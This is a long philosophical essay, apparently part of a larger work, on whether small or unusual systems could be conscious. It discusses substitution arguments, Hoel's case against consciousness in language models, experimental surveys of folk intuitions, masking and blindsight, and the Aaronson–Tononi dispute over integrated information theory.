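Several functional theories face one problem or the other. If global workspace theorists predict experience from a burst of activity across the cortex, a substitute without the burst could give the same reports. If they define the contents of the workspace as whatever a person can report, the prediction can never be wrong. Kleiner and Hoel say that global workspace theory and theories based on the brain's model of its own attention are arguably unfalsifiable in this way, though they are more cautious here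 than about behaviourism. Higher-order theories are open to substitution if they base their predictions on particular internal representations.

In *C-Wars*, Ganesh (2020) replied that there are no substitutions for a broad class of functionalist theories. If consciousness depends only on a function, a substitute with the same function has the same experience, and the prediction doesn't change. That inference is correct, but the reply works only if "function" means input-output behaviour, in which case the theory has the same problem as behaviourism. If "function" means an algorithm, a lookup table can give the same outputs without running that algorithm.

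Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, makes the same point with programs. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it. If a theorist predicts one experience for the program a system actually runs and a different one for the shortest program, swapping the programs is a substitution. If the predictions are always the same, they depend only on the function.

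Kleiner and Hoel hope for theories between these extremes, in which reports constrain the predictions without fully determining them, but in 2021 they knew of none. Functionalists who follow Block seem to have such a theory already, if they treat reports from some systems as good evidence and reports from others as poor evidence.

### A computer that simulates a network

Replacing a brain with a computer simulation preserves much more than the brain's outputs, since the computer also goes through steps that correspond to the activity of each neuron. IIT's proponents still deny that the simulation would be conscious. *Consciousness* (2014) compares it to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The computer itself is as real as a brain, but the paper suggests that it would divide into many tiny systems with low Φ, because each of its components connects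 to only a few others.

Findlay and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2024 on a system small enough to analyse. According to Albantakis, they applied IIT to a simple integrated network and to a toy version of a standard computer that simulated it. The computer reproduced what the network did, but its cause-effect structure was fundamentally different. If IIT is true, the two systems differ in experience even though they are functionally equivalent.

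A computer could simulate the two neurons that excite each other by storing each neuron's state in a memory cell. To take one step, its processor would read one cell, write the result in the other, and then do the same in reverse, using spare memory to keep the old values. The processor would change both cells, and neither would act directly on the other. The processor's physical connections would be the same if it simulated seven neurons or played chess. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes more generally that a computer would fail IIT's test whatever software it ran. The paper also says that an artificial brain made of silicon could be conscious if its parts acted on each other much as neurons do.

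Findlay and colleagues showed what IIT implies about computers, but neither that result nor the comparison with a star gives an independent reason to believe that a simulation lacks experience. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator does add numbers. Functionalists and proponents of IIT disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like addition. Chalmers would probably say it is more like addition, because the memory cells have separate states, and each state depends on the others in the right way through the processor.

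### Language models and lookup tables

Hoel argues that substitution rules out consciousness in today's large language models. He considers a basic model whose connections stay fixed after release. A feedforward network with a single hidden layer could approximate the model's outputs as closely as one likes, and a lookup table could reproduce that network's outputs. This gives a chain of three systems with the same behaviour. If the model reads 1,000 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would need an entry for each of 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, possible inputs. But Hoel's argument requires only that such a table could exist.

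Hoel says that a theory that implies the table is conscious must rely on the table's input-output behaviour alone, because the table has no other relevant feature. The theory would then be as untestable as behaviourism. A testable theory that implies the language model is conscious must therefore rely on some feature that the model has and the table lacks. But that feature varies along the chain while the outputs stay the same, so substitution falsifies this theory too. Hoel concludes that no testable theory can imply that the model is conscious. If the true theory of consciousness is testable, as he assumes, the model isn't conscious.

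This argument uses the table in two incompatible ways. Suppose a theory implies that the model is conscious and the table isn't. Hoel counts this theory as false because the table's outputs suggest consciousness. But he has already said that the table isn't conscious, so on his own view the theory is right about the table and the outputs are misleading. Hoel answers that we would need a reason, independent of both the outputs and the theory, to credit the model but not the table with consciousness. That is a fair demand, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If a table could produce the same words, the words alone are poor evidence that a language model is conscious, but they aren't evidence that it is unconscious.

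A lookup table could also reproduce a person's behaviour over a limited period, so Hoel has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to us. He doubts that anyone can define a human being's input-output function precisely. His main answer is that people learn all the time, so a system with fixed responses can't replace them. A language model seems to remember a conversation only because it receives the whole text again at every turn. Hoel therefore proposes that consciousness requires continual learning, and he leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training.

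The parity counter shows a problem with this proposal. Hoel calls a system static if the same input can't produce different outputs at different times, apart from randomness and changes that the inputs didn't cause. The counter isn't static by that definition, because an input of 1 changes its state from 0 to 1 and the next 1 changes it back. It has memory but hardly learns. Copies A, B and C give the same changing answers for three steps, although none of their connections ever changes and each bit arrives only once.

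For a fixed period, the same method would work on a network that learns. Each copy could pass on the learner's connection strengths as ordinary signals for the next copy to use. A theorist who ties consciousness to physical changes in connections would then face another substitution that keeps the same reports without any of those changes. Hoel cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that fixed feedforward networks can't replace recurrent networks whose connections change, but he notes that much of the proof depends on resource limits. He also says he hasn't ruled out every substitute for a system that learns.

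## Judging whether the resulting system is conscious

Even if a critic builds a system, confirms that it has the right organisation and matches its behaviour to a person's, this does not show that the system lacks experience. To argue that it lacks experience, critics can appeal to people's intuitions, to animals with very small nervous systems, or to processes in the human brain that have the right organisation while the person reports no experience.

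### What people say about companies

Philosophers usually assume that most people would refuse to call a crowd conscious. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested this kind of assumption by asking people with no training in philosophy how natural sentences about an invented company sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). According to Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, the mean rating was 6.3 for "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" and 3.7 for "Acme Corporation experiences great joy". "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, while "Acme Corporation feels regret" scored 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will credit a group with intentions and regrets but not with feelings.

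Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* describes another study by Knobe and Prinz, in which a sorceress gives a chair a mind, so that it thinks, plans and complains. Asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave a mean answer of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. They evidently didn't think feelings required flesh or neurons. Knobe and Prinz thought people might object instead to agents made up of other agents, which resembles the rule Putnam used to exclude swarms of bees.

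Sytsma and Machery's simpler explanation is that a company can't smile, laugh or do anything else that joyful people do. They asked University of Pittsburgh students about behaviour as well as mental states. The students gave "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" a mean rating of 6.2 and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" 1.2. When Sytsma and Machery repeated the original study with 51 students, the gap was similar, with 6.5 for intending to release a product and 2.9 for experiencing joy. People may therefore deny that Acme feels joy because it lacks the behaviour and functional organisation that go with joy.

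A functionalist would deny it for the same reason. Block's population, by contrast, has a person's organisation and controls a body that laughs and cries. People's judgements about an ordinary company are therefore weak evidence of how they would judge Block's case, though they are more relevant to Schwitzgebel's claim about the United States.

The result about regret is also doubtful, because only one of the two sentences included what the regret was about. Sytsma and Machery moved that detail to the other sentence and found 3.9 for "is feeling regret about its recent decision" and 3.2 for "regrets". The difference was not statistically significant, and "Acme Corporation regrets" sounds unfinished. In their next study, which was fairer, they told 48 students about a company whose departments stop work and reflect on their mistakes when cash runs low, and had a stockbroker in the story call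 this depression. "Acme Corporation is depressed" scored 4.1 and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" 4.0. The word "feeling" made no detectable difference, although a study of this size could have missed a modest one. Reuter reports that Adam Arico also found no effect of the word in 2010, when he asked about McDonald's.

Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian made a similar comparison across cultures. Reuter says that they replicated the original pattern but found significant cultural differences. In their abstract, they say that the intuition that groups have no experience is to some extent culturally specific. A critic who says that "we" would never call a crowd conscious should therefore specify whose intuitions they mean.

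### A robot that sees but feels no pain

In 2010, Sytsma and Machery published a study that asked people about a simple robot called Jimmy, which has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In one story Jimmy picks out a box by its colour, and in another it avoids something that would hurt a person. People answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Those without philosophical training gave a mean answer of 5.15 when asked whether Jimmy saw red and 2.54 when asked whether it felt pain. Those with a background in philosophy gave a mean answer of 3.48 for seeing red. A critic who says that a small machine obviously has no experience can therefore cite the public's answers about pain, but not their answers about colour.

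People may use "see" to mean only telling colours apart, which a camera with the right software can do. Sytsma and Ozdemir tested this in 2019 by asking whether Jimmy "experienced" red instead of "saw" it, and the answers did not differ significantly. But Reuter points out that people don't normally use "experience" in the philosophers' sense either.

Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that participants had chosen "saw" because they had no other way to say that Jimmy had registered the colour. They offered a list of statements, including "Jimmy detected green", and asked people to select all that seemed right. Only 7 of 25 people (28%) selected "Jimmy saw green", but when the story was about Timmy, an ordinary student, only 16 of 28 (57%) selected "Timmy saw green". Since Timmy did see green, something about the list probably led people to select too few statements.

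In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma repeated the study with 90 people and blue as the colour. 42% said that the robot saw blue, and 67.5% said that the student did. Sytsma then changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", to match the other statements on the list, and slightly more than half said that the robot saw it. The robot did much the same thing in all three studies, so differences in wording and samples were enough to raise the share who said that it saw the colour or the box from about a quarter to about a half.

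### How much an intuition is worth

People who say that a robot or a company is in pain may not mean that it feels anything, so they may not be answering the question that philosophers want to ask. Reuter and Sytsma described a soldier who is seriously injured but shows no sign of pain, and denies feeling any, until the battle is over. They found that 70.2% of participants preferred to say that during the battle the soldier "has pain but does not feel it".

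People are also unsure about systems physically identical to humans. In 2021, Sytsma and Snater asked participants to imagine that scientists had made an exact physical duplicate of their body, including the brain. On average, participants rated the claim that the duplicate would feel pain when injured 4.25 out of 7, and the claim that it would dream 3.98. Reuter notes that the study had no questions about physical properties, so some participants may have doubted that the copying would work. But materialists already have to reject doubts about whether the copy would feel pain, and if people have those doubts, their doubts about Block's population may have little to do with the radios.

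The name of the imagined system matters too. Fischer and Sytsma studied whether people can conceive of a creature that is physically and behaviourally identical to us but has no consciousness. Liu (2022) reports in *All is Dark Inside* that they take their results to show that the word "zombie" helps make such a creature seem conceivable, and that most participants could not conceive of one when it was called a "duplicate". Block's "little men" and Herzog's thermostat might influence readers in the same way.

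Fiala, Arico and Nichols think such reactions depend on whether we quickly classify something as an agent. On their account, we do so if it has a face, responds to us or moves in certain ways, and we are then inclined to credit it with all sorts of mental states. Slower reasoning can override this inclination. Two neurons in a diagram have none of these cues, so on this theory they would seem unconscious to us whether or not they were. A living brain in a dish would lack most of the cues too.

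*Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe) argues from about two decades of data that philosophical intuitions vary much less than early studies suggested. If that holds for intuitions about consciousness, critics are at least not relying on a local prejudice. But people can agree about something none of them can check, and a seven-neuron network can't report whether it is conscious.

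It seems reasonable to give the intuition some weight when there is no other evidence, and much less when a well-supported theory contradicts it. Scott Aaronson and Tononi have disagreed about this in the case of IIT. The surveys cannot settle the matter, and Reuter says they are not meant to, since asking the public whether global workspace theory or IIT is true would be futile.

### Worms and insects

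The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped its wiring, which includes feedback loops, so it meets any criterion that requires only feedback. Birch notes that it also learns to avoid harmful stimuli. People often learn to avoid a stimulus because it was unpleasant.

The philosopher Michael Tye proposed that if a harmful stimulus makes us behave in some way by causing pain, we may infer that pain also causes similar behaviour in an animal, unless we have reason to think that the animal's behaviour has a different kind of cause. Birch points out that rat spinal cords can also learn avoidance after researchers have disconnected them from the brain. Birch doesn't rule out that the cords or the worms are conscious, but thinks it would be credulous to infer consciousness from this behaviour alone.

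The worm is therefore not the clear case of an unconscious system that the small-network argument needs. But it does show how much a few hundred neurons can do. For example, if a theorist adds learned avoidance to a criterion to exclude the two neurons, the worm will still meet that criterion.

Insects have far more neurons, and some researchers have argued that they are conscious. In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein based such an argument on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that the midbrain is enough for experience, even without a cortex. The midbrain combines information from several senses into a model of the moving body in its surroundings, and uses the model to direct movement. Barron and Klein argue that a part of the insect brain called the central complex does the same job. They conclude that if the midbrain is enough for experience in humans, the central complex should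 be enough in insects.

Birch mainly doubts whether the midbrain is enough for consciousness in humans. Merker relied heavily on children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. He interviewed their carers and analysed thousands of emails from them, which described children turning towards objects and apparently recognising their brothers and sisters. But the children cannot report any experience, and many have some cortex left, which might explain what the carers saw.

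Barron and Klein also cite a study which found that midbrain structures played an important part when people came round from anaesthesia. The same study found a role for cortical areas such as the anterior cingulate. The researchers counted people as conscious when they opened their eyes on command, but Birch objects that unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands.

People who doubt that insects are conscious often reply that engineers could design a robot to do whatever an insect does, and that we wouldn't think the robot was conscious. This is the multiple-realisation argument with a robot as S, so it also needs a reason to think S isn't conscious. If the only reason is that the robot seems unconscious, the example adds nothing to the original doubt about insects.

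In 2020 Birch found no agreement on whether any invertebrate is conscious, or on how to find out. He proposed starting from the hypothesis that we can use a cluster of abilities more easily on things we see consciously than on things we see unconsciously. Researchers could look for the same cluster in bees, and test whether masking a stimulus disrupts all the abilities together while simpler reactions survive. A positive result would be some evidence that bees have conscious and unconscious perception as we do. It would not tell us much about a worm or a network that never had the abilities, since a system might have experience without them.

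### Brain processes that people do not notice

Blindsight is a stronger objection to Merker's theory, because people who have it can report what they experience. They have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do better than chance when experimenters make them choose between possible answers about what is there. Their midbrains are intact, so if we believe their reports, a working midbrain is not enough for conscious vision. It could still be enough for some other experience, because these patients are awake and conscious of many other things.

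Masking produces something similar in healthy people. In one experiment, an arrow pointing left or right appears, followed by a larger arrow that can hide it. People have to say which way the larger arrow points. As Doerig and colleagues describe, they answer faster when the two arrows point the same way, even when they don't consciously perceive the first one. Whether they see it depends on the time between the arrows. They always see it when the gap is long, never when it is short, and on half the trials at some gap in between. At that gap, the experimenter can compare trials on which the stimulus is the same and only the experience differs.

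People can process stimuli in quite sophisticated ways without being conscious of them. Doerig and colleagues cite evidence that people process the meanings of words, and expert chess players analyse positions, without consciously seeing them. A masked stimulus also lasts surprisingly long in the brain. People may see the target after all if a second mask or a magnetic pulse to the brain follows the first mask, so the first mask cannot have erased the target. Studies with magnetic pulses put this period of unconscious processing at up to 420 milliseconds, and a later study put it at up to 450.

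These figures are a problem for the view that feedback is enough for consciousness. If Herzog and colleagues were right that neurons need recurrent loops to hold a stimulus for that long, loops are probably keeping the masked target available while the person sees nothing, which would mean that feedback can occur without experience in an awake person.

The evidence is indirect because it depends on that claim, not on recordings of the loops. A defender of Lamme's theory can also say that the loops holding the target lie within one stage of processing, while the feedback that matters runs from later stages to earlier ones. Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet (2026), in *Consciousness in the Brain*, say that masking experiments and single-cell recordings in primates link awareness more closely to recurrent activity than to the first feedforward sweep. That supports Lamme, but it doesn't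 show that recurrent activity is sufficient for awareness, because a close link can have exceptions.

This form of the objection is stronger than the one that uses a toy network or a crowd. The person concerned judges that there is no experience, and theorists rely on the same kind of judgement when they test their theories. The system is also a human brain, so the theorist cannot reply that it is too small, that it is made of the wrong material, or that the theory was only about people. If a feature can be present in a healthy, awake person's visual system without the person seeing anything, we should not expect it to produce experience in two neurons.

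### Experience without report

The theorist can answer that the masked arrow was conscious but the person failed to report it. Perhaps people experience it for an instant and the mask stops them from remembering it. The second mask might then preserve the memory without changing the experience. Philosophers have long disputed whether we experience more than we can report. Birch asks what method could settle the dispute, since by definition people cannot report the states in question.

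Reports can also be wrong simply because a cautious person may say "I saw nothing" after seeing something very faint. Experimenters guard against this by asking people to guess which way the hidden arrow pointed, since someone who saw nothing should be right half the time. But in 100 guesses, luck typically moves the score up or down by about 5, so someone who faintly saw a few of the arrows and should be right 55% of the time could easily look like someone who saw none.

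Feedback in an anaesthetised brain would be weaker evidence against Lamme than feedback in a masking experiment, where the subject is awake, paying attention and able to answer within a second. Someone under anaesthesia usually can't answer at the time and may not remember afterwards, so the lack of a report doesn't show that they had no experience.

The reply has a problem familiar from the unfolding argument. Feedback became a sign of consciousness only because it accompanied reports, so Lamme's supporters can't dismiss someone's report of not seeing a stimulus just because feedback occurred. They can distrust a particular report for some other reason, such as a test showing that the person forgets such stimuli within half a second. Experimenters could investigate this by asking sooner, or by asking people how confident they are. If the reports stayed the same after every such check, only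 the theory would support the claim that the arrow was conscious.

### Which criteria the evidence can reach

Unconscious processing counts most strongly against the simplest criteria, so critics of those criteria hardly need the small-network argument. A chess player who analyses a position without consciously seeing it surely computes in more than two stages. Two-stage computation is therefore not enough for experience, and we can conclude this without deciding whether a two-line program is conscious. If the argument about masked targets is right, unconscious processing also rules out a criterion that accepts feedback of any kind.

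Global workspace theory is harder to refute this way. Its supporters expect specialised processors to handle words and chess positions unconsciously, as long as the results stay out of the workspace. A counterexample would need a content that the brain broadcast widely while the person sincerely denied being aware of it. But speech is one of the systems that receive the broadcast, so if the person can't report the content, the theorist can say that the broadcast wasn't global. The COGITATE consortium's 2025 study of 256 people doesn't provide a counterexample. According to Perera Molligoda Arachchige and colleagues, it only partially supported the theory's prediction of a burst of activity when a stimulus disappears. A missing burst would be evidence that the burst isn't necessary for experience, but wouldn't count against its being sufficient.

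Higher-order theory is similarly protected from counterexamples. Someone who represents themselves as seeing an arrow will normally say that they see it, so experimenters are unlikely to find the representation together with a sincere denial. IIT's proponents also expect some brain activity to be unconscious, since it may lie outside the local maximum of Φ. For these theories, and for a workspace of eight neurons, the critic still relies mainly on the intuition that the system is too simple to be conscious.

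Human cases provide no evidence against a criterion that requires a person's whole functional organisation. Any awake person with that organisation will also report having experience, so experimenters could not find the organisation in people without the reports. Critics of the criterion have only the intuition about Block's population, and nobody has surveyed people about a crowd that behaves exactly as a person does.

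## Accepting that small or strange systems are conscious

A theorist can reject the intuition that a small network is too simple to be conscious if critics have no further argument for it. IIT's proponents have taken this position furthest. They have a method for working out which small systems are conscious, and they accept its results even where critics find them absurd.

### How IIT reaches its verdict

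IIT's proponents begin with what a system's present state implies about its own past and future. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch give an example with three logic gates, A, B and C, each either on or off. C is an XOR gate, which comes on if exactly one of A and B was on a step earlier. If C is off, A and B must have been both on or both off. C also sends its output to B, which comes on only if all its inputs are on, so B will be off at the next step. The state of C thus constrains the system's past and future. The system's cause-effect structure consists of all such constraints, from single gates and from combinations of gates.

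To find Φ, one cuts the connections that run in one direction between two parts of the system and measures how much the structure changes. Φ is the change from the cut that makes the least difference. If some cut changes nothing, the system is only a collection of parts and Φ is zero.

An older version of the measure is short enough to work out by hand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set it out in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, a blog post of 2014. Take the two neurons that excite each other, and set neuron 1 on or off at random. One step later, neuron 2 is in whatever state neuron 1 was in, so 1 bit of information has passed from neuron 1 to neuron 2. Another bit passes the other way, and

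Φ = 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

If we remove the connection from neuron 2 back to neuron 1, the same formula gives 1 + 0 = 1 bit. IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, gives zero, because nothing now runs from neuron 2 to neuron 1 and a cut in that direction changes nothing. It also gives zero for any other network without loops. The first layer of such a network receives no input from inside the network and the last layer sends no output to the rest of it, so neither can belong to a system in which every part has to affect the rest and respond to it. Once we remove those two layers, the same is true of the next ones in, and so on until no layers remain.

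Most systems contain many overlapping groups of parts with some Φ. IIT's exclusion rule allows only the group with the highest Φ to be conscious, and proponents call that group a complex. Tononi and Koch describe a network of five small, interacting complexes. Using the concepts of IIT 3.0, they give Φ as 0.19 for each complex and 0.03 for the whole network. If IIT is true, each of the five complexes is conscious but the whole network is not. They say the same of two people in conversation, who are each conscious but do not form a conscious pair, because each brain has far more Φ than the pair does. They also apply this reasoning to the United States.

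Their simplest conscious system is a "photodiode" made of a sensor and a memory element. They find it nearly impossible to imagine its experience, which would contain only the distinction between "this" and "not this". Our experience of darkness, by contrast, also excludes the colours, shapes and people we could have seen. They compare the photodiode to matter one degree above absolute zero, which contains some heat although nobody would call it warm. Mallatt (2021), in *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, adds that IIT attributes consciousness to an isolated proton, because its three quarks interact.

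### A DVD player with more Φ than a brain

Aaronson could accept a little consciousness in a photodiode, but he objected that some very simple systems have more Φ than a human brain. One of his examples is a calculation that DVD players use to correct errors. It treats a list of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and works out the polynomial's value at n points. For the list 2, 0, 1, the polynomial is 2 + x², and its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 6 and 11. (Real codes keep only the remainder after dividing each value by a large prime p, so the values stay below p.) Every output depends on every input, and however we divide the system in two, as much information as possible passes between the parts.

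The older measure could not handle this. It requires one to find the division across which the least information passes, relative to the size of the smaller part. Here every division tied, and different divisions gave different values of Φ. Aaronson got a definite answer by discarding half of the outputs and putting copies of the other half in their place:

Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p bits.

This is half of all the information in the system. He noted the irony of getting a large Φ by making the system less integrated. If n is 10^14, which he thought existing computers could manage, and p is larger than n, then Φ is more than 2 × 10^15 bits. In his view, this exceeds any plausible upper limit for a brain's Φ.

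A formula is not a physical system, and a real logic gate connects to only a few others. Aaronson replied to this possible objection that a network can integrate information well even with few connections per gate. In an expander graph, each node might have only three connections, but every group of nodes, up to a certain size, connects to more nodes than it contains. This makes it hard to split the network into two large parts by cutting only a few connections. If XOR gates are placed at the nodes and their outputs are fed back in as inputs, the network has loops and a high Φ but does nothing intelligent. Such wiring takes up a lot of space, as the brain's does.

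He denied only that a high Φ is sufficient for consciousness. He granted that it might be necessary and might be a useful rule of thumb for finding the conscious parts of a brain.

### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi accepted the conclusion in a 14-page reply. Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi also called the expander graph unnecessary, because a large flat grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. Cutting a square grid of N gates in half severs about √N links, so Φ grows roughly as √N. A grid of 10,000 gates would have a Φ of about 100. Cutting a line of gates in half severs only one link, so its Φ stays tiny however long the line is. If IIT is true, a big enough grid has a rich experience and a line of the same gates has almost none.

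A grid would need about 10^30 gates to match the 10^15 bits of Φ in Aaronson's code, and nobody will ever build one that large. But a theorist who claims that consciousness is identical to a maximum of Φ has to accept what that claim implies about possible grids as well as actual ones.

The grid doesn't need to be active, either. *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* (Pruss, 2024) describes a grid in which every XOR gate is off. The gates receive only zeros, so they stay off forever, but Φ still grows as √N. This is because, under IIT, a cause-effect structure includes what would happen if the gates were in other states. Tononi and Koch similarly say that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it is able to fire, and would stop contributing if a drug disabled it, even though it would be just as silent. They therefore have to reject Maudlin's premise that experience depends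 only on a system's activity at the time. Unlike the claim about the static grid, their claim about silent neurons can be tested, and Albantakis reports that researchers are now doing so.

### Whether a theory may overrule clear cases

Tononi argued that common sense is a poor test of a theory, since people once found it obvious that the sun goes round the earth. Aaronson replied that we can't check a theory of consciousness against the facts until we agree on what "consciousness" means, and that clear cases fix the meaning. If a new thermometer showed that ice is hotter than boiling water, we would conclude that it was measuring something other than heat, because part of what we mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Similarly, he thought, we start out knowing that people are conscious and that walls are not. A theory might surprise us about fish or coma patients, but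 if it implies that a grid of logic gates is more conscious than a person, it isn't a theory of consciousness.

Adam McKenty, a reader of the blog, found a flaw in this comparison. We can feel the heat of many kinds of objects, but each of us knows only one consciousness directly. Someone who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might conclude that frying pans are always cold because they have no plug or switch. Aaronson agreed, and said that heat should instead be compared to the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence.

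He conceded more than he seems to have noticed. If the clear cases are about observable signs, the grid proves only that Φ and those signs don't always occur together. IIT's proponents already accept this, since they hold that a loop-free machine could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. The grid might then have experience without showing any sign of it. But that possibility is no reason to believe that it does, so Tononi had to turn to evidence to support the claim.

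Tononi cited the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion. Surgeons can remove it with hardly any effect on a patient's consciousness. Its modules have few connections to each other, so IIT predicts that it integrates little information. Aaronson asked how anyone knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious, since it might have its own experience, separate from ours, which nobody can report. If Tononi rejects that idea as implausible, he is relying on the common sense that he refused to apply to the grid.

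Another reader, Matt, replied that Tononi needs only the weaker fact that the cerebellum doesn't contribute to the consciousness a patient can describe. IIT predicts which neurons belong to that consciousness, and the prediction seems correct. I find this persuasive as a defence of the evidence, but it means the evidence may confirm IIT's account of where human experience occurs without showing whether a system that reports nothing has experience.

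Tononi also appealed to the experience of looking at a blank screen. We are aware of countless points, each to the left or right of others and nearer or farther away. He argued that some physical mechanism must specify all these relations, as a grid does through its connections. Aaronson answered that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall does not. A rope also has an orderly arrangement of points, yet according to IIT a line of gates is hardly conscious.

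A reader called Will suggested a better version of Tononi's argument, that many brain structures associated with consciousness look roughly like grids. Albantakis describes later work developing this idea, in which Andrew Haun and Tononi found that the relations in a grid's cause-effect structure, such as inclusion and connection, mirror the relations between regions of space as we experience them. If a conscious brain contains grids, this could explain why space feels extended to us, but it doesn't show that a grid would feel anything on its own.

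Aaronson's remaining objection was that the theory's starting points don't lead to Φ in particular. He asked why, if they did, its proponents had kept changing the definition. The loop-free pair of neurons, for example, has a Φ of 1 bit under the older formula but zero in IIT 3.0. Albantakis and Barbosa (2023) have since presented another version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which they also illustrate with very simple networks.

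It is also unclear what it would mean for a grid to have a large amount of consciousness. A critic in Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* points out that IIT's proponents can't mean that the grid has ten times as many experiences as you, or experiences that are ten times as loud. Tononi and Koch say that a system with more Φ exists more fully in itself, but this comparison is also obscure.

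According to Pautz (2018), IIT is attractive because it is a simple and elegant theory that links consciousness to the physical world. Such a theory could reasonably overrule the intuition that grids are not conscious if the evidence for it were strong enough. But Mallatt notes that every theory based on recurrent activity can explain the cerebellum and split brains. He thinks IIT's predictions about deep sleep, anaesthesia and seizures are more distinctive. Those predictions are about brains, though, and someone who thinks high Φ is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness could make most of them too.

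### Functional theories with a smallest conscious system

Acceptance is less common among other theorists. Albantakis cites a 2006 paper by Lamme for the view that any system with all of a theory's essential features would be at least minimally conscious. On this view, the two neurons are no longer a counterexample to Lamme's theory, but the masking experiments still count against it. If feedback of any kind is enough, Lamme must say that the loops holding information about a masked arrow in the brain are conscious, although the person reports seeing nothing.

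The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum come close to accepting that a small workspace could be conscious. In 2021 they proposed the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal version of global workspace theory. Albantakis describes it as a minimal model of a conscious system, and says the Blums want to explain real feelings, not just simulated ones. The machine uses an expressive inner language called Brainish for inner speech, vision and sensation. Nobody has yet worked out Brainish in detail. The Blums leave open what the "feeling of consciousness" is, and suggest that IIT might help. They accept that a simple machine could be conscious, but a machine with such a language would need many more than five neurons.

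Most supporters of global workspace theory refuse to call toy workspaces conscious. Albantakis argues that they must accept some simplest conscious system if their theory is complete, because a complete theory gives necessary and sufficient conditions that we can apply to any physical system. She suggests that we resist this conclusion because consciousness and intelligence go together in the animals we know. In computer simulations, small artificial agents evolved more integrated information in complex environments. This might explain the association even if consciousness doesn't require intelligence.

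Albantakis is right that a theory must have a simplest case. If we measure simplicity by the number of neurons, some qualifying system must have the fewest. But that system might have a billion neurons, if the theory requires abilities that no smaller network can have. Critics object to how small the simplest case is, with only two neurons, or eight, and her argument gives no reason to expect so small a number.

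A functionalist who accepts that the eight-neuron workspace is conscious has to explain how its experience differs from ours. Albantakis doubts that global workspace theory can do this, because small and large workspaces both broadcast. The functionalist could count the contents that a workspace can broadcast. The eight-neuron workspace has two, left light and right light, while a person has an enormous number. Its experience would then be extremely poor, much as IIT's proponents say of the photodiode. Counting contents would not explain why seeing a light feels different from hearing a bell, which IIT's proponents try to explain by the shape of the cause-effect structure.

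### Many subjects in one brain

Anyone who accepts small conscious systems faces the large-network argument, that one brain must then contain a vast number of conscious parts. For a rough count, suppose that a brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 outgoing connections each, and that one connection in a thousand has a partner running the other way. Each neuron then has one mutual partner on average, which makes

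10^11 / 2 = 5 × 10^10 pairs.

If every such pair is conscious, there are fifty billion tiny subjects in your head, together with all the larger groups that they form.

Under IIT's exclusion rule, most of these small systems are not conscious. A pair of neurons inside the brain's main complex is excluded because it overlaps with a group that has far more Φ. Tononi and Koch derive the rule from the claim that experience is definite. They argue that a visual experience has a particular content, neither less nor more, so its physical basis must be one particular set of neurons. They add that treating every overlapping set as conscious would count the same causes several times.

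Neither reason is conclusive. Each experience could have definite content even if another experience, also with definite content, occurred in an overlapping set of neurons. A large loop and a small loop inside it both exist as physical structures, so recognising both adds no new causes to the world.

The rule also makes consciousness change abruptly. Suppose that each half of a brain has a Φ of 10 by itself and the whole brain has a Φ of 12. If surgeons could gradually weaken the 200 million fibres that join the halves, the whole brain's Φ would at some point drop from just above 10 to just below it. Tononi and Koch predict that one mind would then suddenly become two, after a minimal change in communication between the halves. People who have had these fibres cut do seem to have two separate streams of experience, which gives some support to the idea that the mind splits, but not that it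 splits suddenly.

Even with the rule, a brain may contain many subjects, as long as they don't overlap. Tononi and Koch allow for minor complexes alongside the major one, and suggest that these might carry out some of the skilled behaviour we think of as unconscious. The cerebellum could also contain many small complexes if its modules have any loops of their own, because its integration as a whole is low.

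A global workspace theorist has no comparable rule. Albantakis points out that nothing in the theory settles whether a small workspace inside a larger one is separately conscious. The theorist could accept that it is. Our impression of being single subjects doesn't rule this out, because the subject that controls speech would have that impression whether or not there were others. In split-brain patients, the half that speaks is unaware of the other. The large-network argument therefore leaves the theorist with billions of extra subjects that play no part in explaining what people say or do, but it doesn't reveal a contradiction.

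### Evidence that stops short of tiny systems

No experiment can tell us whether a photodiode has a little experience or none. People in dreamless sleep report nothing when they wake, yet Tononi and Koch expect that some small complex in the sleeping brain still has a Φ above zero. They suggest a practical threshold below which people don't report feeling much. But the same reports would fit a theory on which experience begins only at that threshold, or at any other value too low to produce a report. Critics can therefore call the choice of threshold arbitrary.

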